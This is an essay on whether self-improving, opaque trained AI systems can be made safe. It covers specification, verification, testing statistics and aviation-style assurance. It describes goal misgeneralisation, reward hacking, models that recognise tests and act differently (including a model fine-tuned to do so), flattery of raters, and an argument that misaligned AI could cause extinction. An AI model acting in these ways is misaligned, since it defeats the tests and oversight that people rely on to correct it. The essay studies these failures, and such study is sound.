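# Can self-improving learned AI systems be made safe if humans cannot understand their internal design?

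## Trained systems, engineered systems and self-improvement

A self-improving AI system changes its own workings, or builds its successor, in order to perform better. For decades this was a subject for theory and fiction, but it now partly describes how AI companies work, since AI models write much of the code used to build later models. Developers create these models by setting up a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's behaviour looks right. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can have good grounds for calling such a system safe, and whether those grounds would still hold after the system next changes itself.

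### Two ways of making a machine

An engineer designing a lift starts with a safety requirement, such as that the motor must have no power while the car door or the landing door is open. The engineer then picks a design that meets it, such as a switch on each door, with both switches wired in series to the motor so that current flows only when both doors are shut. Each switch has one stated function, and an inspector can trace the wire from end to end. Since each of the two doors is either open or shut, there are four cases, and a person can check them all on paper and confirm that the motor runs in only one.

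The requirement in that exercise is a *specification*, a precise statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. Going through the four cases is *verification*, which means showing, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers. *Top-down assurance* is the whole approach of starting from stated requirements and showing that the design meets them. Verification is limited to the cases covered, and the four cases here assume that a switch always registers the true position of its door. If a worn switch sticks, the lift can move with a door open, even though the check was correct for a lift with working switches.

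Now suppose the owner wants the doors to stay open while somebody stands in the doorway, and installs a camera. Nobody knows how to write rules that identify a person from pixel values, so developers collect thousands of pictures, label each one "person" or "clear", and train a neural network on them. The network is a long formula that multiplies and adds the pixel values in successive layers to produce a score. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its *weights*. A *loss* function measures how far the scores are from the labels. *Gradient descent* works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves the weight a little that way, and repeats.

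Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and its output is *w* × *x*. The training example has *x* = 2 and a correct answer of 6, and *w* starts at 1. The output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error (the loss) is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, which means that the loss falls as *w* rises. Moving *w* against the slope by a twentieth of the slope's size gives *w* = 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step gives 2.28, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3 without a programmer entering that value.

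Large language models start out the same way, with billions of weights and the next piece of a text as the correct answer. *Reinforcement learning* handles tasks with no correct answer to copy. The model tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely.

The camera network is a *bottom-up system*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training or accumulated experience and not from a design written by people. People chose things such as the pictures, the loss and the size of the network, but not the rule that the network ends up applying to a picture. They also cannot check that rule the way the inspector checked the switches, because there are too many possible pictures. Even for small greyscale images, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, the number of possibilities has more than 24,000 digits.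 Developers therefore test on a sample, which supports conclusions only about situations like those in it. If all the pictures came from an office building, the network may fail in a hospital, where people pass through the doors lying on trolleys. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested in and those it later meets.

A rule that no one designed can still be easy to understand. No one designed *w* = 3 in the one-weight model, yet anyone can see that the model triples its input. Human design doesn't guarantee understanding either, since people may have written every line of an old payroll program and the staff who maintain it today still can't tell what a small edit will do. Here, *opaque* describes a system whose internal workings, such as its weights, people can inspect but cannot explain well enough to predict its behaviour. Today's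 large networks are opaque in this sense. They could become less so as knowledge improves, even though they will still have come from training. Their opacity is the main obstacle to checking them. If people could read a trained network as easily as a wiring diagram, its origin would hardly matter, though someone would still have to say what the network should do.

### Three meanings of self-improvement

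People use "self-improvement" for at least three activities, and a safety check has something different to examine in each.

One way a trained system can improve itself is through further training. The model learns from new data, some of which it may have produced itself, and this changes its weights, potentially all of them at once. A person can learn very little from a list of the differences between the old and new weights.

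An AI agent can also change itself by editing its own software. An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it, which supplies instructions, memory and tools such as a web browser. The agent can rewrite that program without changing the model's weights. A programmer can read this kind of change line by line, but it is harder to predict what an opaque model will do with its new tools. Further training and software edits both count as *self-modification* when the system itself makes the change.

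The remaining meaning of self-improvement is building a *successor*, a new system built or trained largely by an earlier one. The earlier model writes training code, runs experiments and may also generate or grade the data. A fresh training run then produces a new set of weights. The word "self" applies loosely here, because the old model does not change. What people established about the old weights may not hold for the new ones. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses *recursive self-improvement* to mean the fully autonomous form of this process, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

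### How much of the building AI does now

AI development has not reached that far end, but it has gone much of the way, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its own progress. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code first came out in February 2025. That figure covers lines merged to production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company believes this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more lines do not always mean more work done.

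A test that Anthropic repeats with each new model gives a cleaner comparison. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. These results are useful for like-for-like comparisons between models and with the human, but they don't mean that real training runs go 52 times faster, because the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

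In that test somebody else has set the goal, and the evidence on whether models can choose what to do next is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the human researcher had gone on a detour, and asked models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. By September the company was describing Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

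None of these numbers measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious outside attempt to measure this. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models and takes no payment from the companies. Its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks (roughly, tasks that a program or another model can grade) about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

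The public case for that doubling relies on a single index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, which METR says may be because Anthropic understated its earlier results or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

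There is public evidence that progress has accelerated, but the cause is harder to establish. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident in ruling out faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate, so they mostly have to trust METR's judgment about the cause. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

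If the doubling is right, the effect on individual researchers must be well above a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With experiment compute unchanged, 2 to 3 times the output then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster, and calls the number very uncertain. Kwa (2026), also of METR, starts from the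 eightfold rise in code and gets only a lower bound, a gain of more than 2 from coding agents alone, and others at METR disagree even with that. The two results are compatible, but they leave a wide range of possible values.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, acceleration is "dramatic" if progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed this threshold. As METR understands it, AI still cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" there.

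### The 2017 exchange

Researchers were debating how to keep such a process safe before it existed. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held its Beneficial AI conference in California. One of the draft design principles discussed there, on recursive self-improvement, was that humans should be the main designers and creators of AI systems, and that any system that writes or changes algorithms, including its own, must preserve the "verifiable safety of the full new system". Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA and the company NNAISENSE, included the draft in the slides for *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017) and called its approach "wrong and unsafe".

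The draft's reasoning seems to be that when a system rewrites itself, its good record belongs to the old version. Trusting the new version because of that record assumes that the change did no harm, which is what is in doubt. Each change therefore needs a demonstration that the new version meets a stated specification before it takes over. The demonstration has to cover the full system because parts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, a faster door motor and a slower door sensor may each pass inspection but together trap someone's arm. Each round of self-improvement is also another chance for a small error to go unnoticed, and a later version may be too capable for anyone to correct. On this view, the system should not make a change if nobody can produce the demonstration.

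Steunebrink thought this put the effort in the wrong place. According to the slides, what matters is whether the AI understands how a chain of actions and events leads to the violation of an ethical constraint. This understanding has to grow from "baby beginnings" through teaching and repeated tests under pressure, so teachers carry more responsibility than programmers. Self-modifications should be small and reversible, and the system should keep or drop them based on experience rather than proofs. Another argument in the slides is that a controller must be at least as powerful as the entity it controls, so an AI that outgrows humans can be controlled only by itself. Its values must settle before it can stop someone from pressing the off-switch.

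The premise about power is doubtful as stated, since a door switch can stop a much more powerful motor. The deadline is a more serious point, but it also creates a difficulty, because someone has to be able to tell that the values have settled. With an opaque system, the evidence for that is its behaviour so far, and the draft principle was meant to improve on that kind of evidence.

The two camps were also closer than "wrong and unsafe" suggests, because both relied on stated requirements. Steunebrink wanted them stated as goals and constraints, and had in mind an architecture that stores its knowledge in small separate pieces that can be added, observed and removed individually. The draft's supporters needed a specification for a whole system. By contrast, the language models that now write most of Anthropic's code spread their knowledge across billions of weights that training adjusts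 together, and no one has written down everything these models should and should not do in a form that a proof could use.

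## Why trained systems are harder to specify

Developers of a trained system write down one exact requirement, the loss or reward used in training. It only scores the examples that come up in training, so it isn't a full specification. Many different internal rules can earn the same score on those examples. Which one the system learns depends on factors that nobody stated as requirements, such as the starting weights and the structure of the network. The system's behaviour in a new case depends on which rule it learned, so the stated requirement doesn't determine it.

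Adding a second adjustable number, *b*, to the one-weight model shows this. The output is now *w* × *x* + *b*, and the only training example is still *x* = 2 with a correct answer of 6. Every pair of numbers for which 2*w* + *b* = 6 has a loss of zero. Because the formula multiplies *w* by 2 but not *b*, gradient descent changes *w* twice as much as *b*. If it starts from *w* = 1 and *b* = 0, it ends at *w* = 2.6 and *b* = 0.8. If it starts from zero for both, it ends at *w* = 2.4 and *b* = 1.2. Both models give the correct answer for the training example, but for *x* = 10 they give 26.8 and 25.2. Designers who wanted the model to triple its input would have expected 30.

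A second example, such as *x* = 5 with a correct answer of 15, would leave only one solution here. But a language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and its inputs vary in far more ways, so nobody knows which examples would be enough to leave only one.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot memorise a sequence of moves. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled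 the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. It can be worse than ordinary incompetence, because a skilled agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, which can make the failure look milder than it is. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and it continued to the right after passing it.

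Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the problem by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, after which agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. The fix is easy to make, but somebody first has to notice that two things always went together in training.

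A system can learn a wrong goal that matches the training reward only imperfectly. In another of the 2021 experiments, agents used keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

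Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,266 school maths problems turned into multiple-choice questions. The training data contained no errors, but the correct answer was always option A. On new questions with shuffled options, the model chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% right, which is close to guessing. After training on shuffled options, the same model got 67% right.

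The models retained some of their ability to do maths. A judge model found that in about two thirds of Qwen2.5-3B's responses, the reasoning supported the correct answer but the final choice was wrong. A stricter numerical check put the share at 19%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted, but an 8-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, so size alone doesn't predict which models resist. All of these models are far smaller than the ones that now write code for AI companies.

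The researchers then gave the biased models another 200 training steps with shuffled options. Some recovered, but two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from other subjects, such as biology and management. The sample is small, but it shows that further training can repair a fault where developers look for it and leave it in place elsewhere. This matters more than the earlier result for a system that keeps training itself.

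### What a specification would need

The CoinRun reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin and rewarded the agent for reaching it. More often, designers can't measure what they want, so training rewards a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, nobody can compute whether advice is good, but a company can collect user ratings. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, warns that such feedback may reward the appearance of correctness. Over a long task, a slight difference between the trained and intended objectives can affect many actions before anyone detects it. Grading each step helps where someone can check the steps individually, but the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics. The review finds no evidence that such grading catches an agent that pursues the wrong objective throughout a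 long task.

A bad proxy is in one way harder to detect than goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent scored badly on its reward once the coin moved, so anyone still measuring the reward would have seen the problem. But a model that flatters its users can keep earning high ratings indefinitely.

Even designers who know exactly what they want may be unable to define it. The lift doors, for example, must stay open while a person stands in the doorway. A proof about the camera network would need a definition of "person" in terms of pixel values, and nobody has one. A self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians raises the same problem. Most people would say that the rule covers somebody pushing a bicycle, sitting in a wheelchair or lying in the road after a fall, but they can't turn those judgments into a formula. Developers therefore label pictures, but many rules fit any finite set of labels,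 so the labels don't determine which rule the developers intend. They could also use a second trained network as the definition, but a proof would then show only that the two networks agree.

"Harm" is harder to specify than "pedestrian", because it depends on consequences and consent, and people disagree about it. A surgeon who cuts a patient open may be helping, and a lender who turns someone down may be sparing that person a ruinous debt. Some requirements, by contrast, mention only things that the machine already contains, such as "the motor has no power while either switch is open" or "the program never writes to files outside this folder". Formal methods are much easier to start applying to these requirements, but such requirements cover only part of what people mean by safety.

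Suppose, finally, that someone does produce a precise requirement for the whole system. An engineer would normally divide it among the parts, as with the lift, where each switch monitors one door and the wiring combines their signals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone, give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example of such a design. Its engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant, they write in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A trained network has layers and weights, but no list of what each is responsible for, so an engineer cannot divide the requirement among them.

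Assigning each part a job in advance doesn't necessarily help. The CoinRun agents had a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come, and an *actor*, which used those estimates in training to learn which moves to make. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned about the coin.

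### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky and Soares base a much larger argument on this point. They describe bottom-up systems such as today's language models as "grown, not crafted", which is also the title of their second chapter. Experts can know a great deal about the training process and still know little about the system it produces.

*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…* describes an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, any of which could lead it to paint the barn red. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mixture of such drives. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that this mixture would be odd because gradient descent tends to strengthen whatever improves behaviour most easily. Similarly, evolution gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts rather than an understanding of winter, which would have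 required a far better brain. For a chatbot, "do what is helpful" and "do what people rate as helpful" fit the training data equally well, and Yudkowsky and Soares take the flattery of recent models as a sign that they are learning the second.

Finally, they argue that an AI with more intelligence and more options would find new ways to satisfy its drives, that these would have little to do with what its makers wanted, and that human extinction would be a side effect. They compare this to the human taste for sweet food, which was once a good guide to nutrition and persisted after people invented sweets.

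The claims about training fit the experiments with coins and option A quite well. The claim that this leads to catastrophe has much less support, because it relies heavily on the analogy with evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complains that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company's co-founder Chris Olah likes to say generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares training to raising a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which decide roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Developers similarly choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Amodei infers that they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour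 and so struggle to rule it out. He attributes this to limited knowledge, which he thought at the time could change within five to ten years through research on understanding networks' internal workings.

The metaphor is vague about what people don't know. Sean Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* is more exact. Engineers know what they train a language model to do and every arithmetic operation it performs, and anyone can look up the final weights of an open model. But engineers often don't know why the model picks up abilities that nobody trained for, or which weights produce a given behaviour, and these are the gaps that matter for specification.

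### What training tends to find

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, thinks we can infer very little about what training will produce from the fact that many rules fit the data. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Pope and Nora Belrose, tests that inference on a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of input-output rules that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of those rules fail on other sums. Judging by the count alone, we would expect a useless network, but the trained network could add numbers it had not been trained on.

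The essay cites work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad rules. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to be nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These bad networks were often close to the good ones, yet ordinary training still reached a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is strongly biased towards rules that generalise in useful ways.

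Belrose and Pope's reply is a good one to anyone who argues only from the number of rules that fit the training data, and the 2% result in CoinRun supports it. Countless strange rules would have fitted those few randomly placed coins, but the agents mostly learned to go for the coin. Belrose and Pope accept that many rules fit, and dispute only the inference that training will probably end at a bad one. They don't supply the missing requirement, because people have observed a helpful tendency but haven't stated and checked it. They also leave open which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Their point that a network trained as a whole usually beats one assembled from separate modules even explains why trained systems are likely to keep lacking parts with stated duties.

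Pope also rejects the comparison with evolution. Evolution works on genomes, which set up how a brain learns, while gradient descent works directly on what a network has learned. A modern human who loves ice cream is a new learner who grew up with ice cream around, so the example is a poor model of one trained system meeting a new situation. The objection weakens the last step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but doesn't affect the coin experiments, which did put trained systems in new situations.

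How well anyone knows these tendencies is a separate question from whether they are favourable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them unlike anything in its training. The agents' choices were orderly, even though the reward did not specify what to do in these cases. Brown and Young fitted a single score to every object for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. They could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history using a simple model.

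That is encouraging for efforts to study step three, the unwritten criteria, scientifically. But the criteria were not always what a designer would want. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Preferences also don't carry over reliably between experiments. These agents mostly generalised by shape, whereas one of the 2021 agents, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Predicting the preferences of a system that goes through many rounds of further training would require accounting for its whole training history, and so far the method works only for toy mazes.

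A different reply is that nobody needs to write down what "harm" or "pedestrian" means, because a model trained on human text has already learned it. Pope makes a similar point by comparing AI training with evolution. Evolution couldn't aim human desires at genetic fitness because early humans had no such concept, whereas a model will have concepts of what people value. This reply addresses the lack of formal definitions, and relying on learned concepts is a promising way to get good behaviour. People also teach each other what harm is without a formula, and some developers now train models on principles written in ordinary language.

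However, a model can have a concept without acting on it. The option-A models worked out the right number and then chose something else. A model will also have learned both "helpful" and "rated as helpful" from human text, and the training data may not determine which one it acts on. Learned concepts help verification even less, because the definition is inside the opaque network, where no proof can use it.

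A learned concept may also fail when another process searches hard for ways to satisfy it. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect it to pick something like cleaning the room forever and never operating. They offer this as a reason to doubt that such a system would scheme, which seems fair, but the example also shows that a learned standard can give its best score to a useless plan.

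### Norms that tests cannot separate

If neither the reward nor the training process determines the rule, developers can still test the finished system. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that an AI that wants to help and one whose odd drives merely happen to produce helpful behaviour would look the same in typical cases. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalises this idea in a theorem about *normative indistinguishability*. Two systems are normatively indistinguishable if they follow different norms but produce the same observable behaviour, with the same probabilities, in every test the evaluator runs.

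The theorem has three assumptions. The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of interactions. Systems may respond to hints that correlate with being in a test, such as the style of the prompts. And there are two systems that behave identically throughout the tested interactions but differently somewhere else. Under these assumptions, no way of scoring the test transcripts can tell the two systems apart better than chance, and repeating the same tests doesn't help. This is because the probability of any transcript depends on the evaluator's moves, the hints present and the system's responses, which are all the same for both systems. Every possible transcript is therefore equally likely from either one.

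The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem is less surprising than it may sound. It doesn't show that such pairs are common, or that training tends to produce the bad member of a pair. Santos-Grueiro explicitly allows that biases in training may constrain behaviour outside the tests, so the result is compatible with Pope's view. But anyone who relies on those biases needs evidence for them beyond the test results.

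To show that the third assumption can hold, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. In a toy example of the same mechanism, an agent has to cross a grid with deadly lava. In 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, but in real use they appear only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another also minimizes steps, and takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Both pass every test. The second agent need not be aware that it is deceiving anyone, just as the CoinRun agent had no plan to deceive.

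Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and real use. The probability of any action can differ by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the amount of information that the system's observations carry about which setting it is in, assuming that the two are equally likely beforehand. If *I* is 0.02 (in natural units), the limit is √0.04, or 20 percentage points. If *I* is zero, behaviour in the two settings must match. Making tests more realistic therefore helps, but real use brings new tasks, users and tools, and those differences carry information about which setting the system is in. A successor may also notice hints that the earlier model missed, in which case the same clean test results would be weaker evidence about the successor.

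## Why testing alone falls short: the case for top-down assurance

Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns systems that a given set of tests cannot distinguish. Even if the tests were ideal, drawn at random from the situations the system will meet in use, passing all of them would support only a limited claim about how often the system fails, and a short calculation gives the limit.

### What a clean record shows

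Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails once in a hundred trials on average will pass a hundred in a row about 37% of the time, so a hundred passes are poor evidence that a system does better. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value that would give a clean record a 5% chance, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

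The "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials alone can't show that. For continuous running, *t* hours without a failure give a bound of 3/*t* per hour.

Civil aviation shows how quickly testing alone becomes impractical. The usual target for a failure that could bring down a large aircraft is less than one per billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this target comes from aiming for less than one accident per 10 million hours for the whole aircraft, then dividing that limit equally among an assumed 100 or so failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. To show by testing alone that one system meets the target, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours, which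 would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or more than three centuries with a thousand copies running day and night.

Two papers made this argument in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years, on average, to see a single failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an observer who has seen *t* hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about the system, should expect a 50:50 chance of another *t* hours without one. Such an observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. Someone who tests for only a thousand hours can end up expecting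 a million failure-free hours only if they more or less believed the system was that reliable before testing it.

Testing also finds faults that people can then fix, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that show up often are fixed first, which leaves the rare ones. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six test programs and found that the last bug to be removed before each program met the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

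Most AI systems don't need to be as reliable as an autopilot. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) suggest one failure in a thousand as "weak" assurance, one in a million as "modest" and one in a billion as "strong", with perhaps one in a trillion for risks to human existence. They call these figures speculative. The acceptable failure rate also depends heavily on how widely people use the system. If a model has passed a million trials without failure and handles ten million tasks a day, it could still fail up to about 30 times a day by the rule of three. That may be acceptable for spelling mistakes but intolerable for leaked passwords.

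It is also easier to run three billion trials on a language model than to fly three billion hours, since a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits the first paper after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit. But they point out that the main doubts then shift to the test set-up and to whatever decides if each trial was a pass. For AI systems, another model often makes that decision. If it can't detect a certain kind of failure, a billion passes are no evidence that the failure is rare.

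### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three only works if the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to infer a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Self-improvement is one cause of distribution shift, because people give a more capable model harder tasks, more tools and less supervision. A test set drawn from last year's use then no longer matches this year's.

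The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Butler and Finelli take the failure probability per input to be constant, and note that a system whose failure rate varies would need even more testing. Suppose that an AI agent runs in 10,000 copies and updates itself once a week. Each version runs for at most 1.68 million hours in total. A week without failures would then give an upper bound of one failure per 560,000 hours, which is nearly 1,800 times the rate allowed by the aviation target. The count restarts after each update. Hours from earlier versions can still provide some evidence, but only if there are grounds for thinking that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour.

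An update meant to improve a system can make it worse. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a bad fix to an ordinary bug can make a program worse by any amount, and the only way they could see to rule this out was to run the fixed program for a long time. In some large systems with long histories of repair, reliability levelled off because the next fix was as likely to do damage as to help. The programmers who made those fixes could read the code, but no one can read the changes made by a round of further training in that way. If a system tries many changes and keeps whichever pass its tests, bad ones will sometimes get through by luck. Statistical tests for sequences of self-changes try to control this problem.

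Finally, the system must behave the same way in tests as it does in use. An autopilot can't treat a test flight differently unless someone builds in that ability, but researchers have repeatedly found that language models can often recognise a test, and that some behave differently when they do. More trials of the same kind don't help, as with Santos-Grueiro's indistinguishable systems.

### Where aviation gets its confidence

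Nobody has tested airliner software for 340,000 years, yet airliners have a very good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have both worked on safety-critical computing for decades, attribute this to what engineers know before testing begins. The engineers list the hazards and derive requirements that would prevent them. They write specifications and check that these meet the requirements, then check that the program meets the specifications. They must also show that anything in the program that no requirement called for, such as the unused parts of a software library, is harmless. This process, called top-down assurance, produces a reasoned case that the system contains few or no faults.

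Such a case lets engineers conclude more from the same test. If they are 95% confident that a system has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby write, then *n* hours without a failure justify expecting about 10*n* more, compared with *n* for a system they know nothing about. They also don't need confidence in the full billion hours at the start. A new aircraft type has only a few planes in its first year, so confidence in 100,000 hours of flight might be enough. That takes 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies could finish in six weeks. The first year's flying then provides evidence for the second year's, and so on. Earlier passengers bear a somewhat higher risk. The method also assumes that the future will be like the past, so every software update needs its own argument.

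A trained network offers no such starting point, because its developers can't give reasons why it will behave correctly in every case that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for machine learning at present. (Even full understanding would leave some questions open, because certain properties of programs are undecidable in general.) They conclude that nobody can justify strong confidence in learned systems from their internal workings, which doesn't mean the systems are unsafe. They advise making safety depend as little as possible on the learned parts and surrounding those parts with simpler layers, the last of them a verified safeguard if possible. For example, an AI can be allowed to fly a drone without other restrictions if ordinary navigation software can keep the drone inside a permitted block of airspace. The safety argument for that software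 doesn't depend on the AI's weights, so it still holds after retraining, as long as the AI can't change the software.

The weak point is perception, because a guard on a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians and usually gets them from a trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle, as unknown and as a bicycle again, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified braking rule would not have helped with that information. Simpler guards avoid trained perception, but they tend to brake abruptly and miss many kinds of accident, so Bloomfield and Rushby accept that developers will also need to make the learned parts more reliable.

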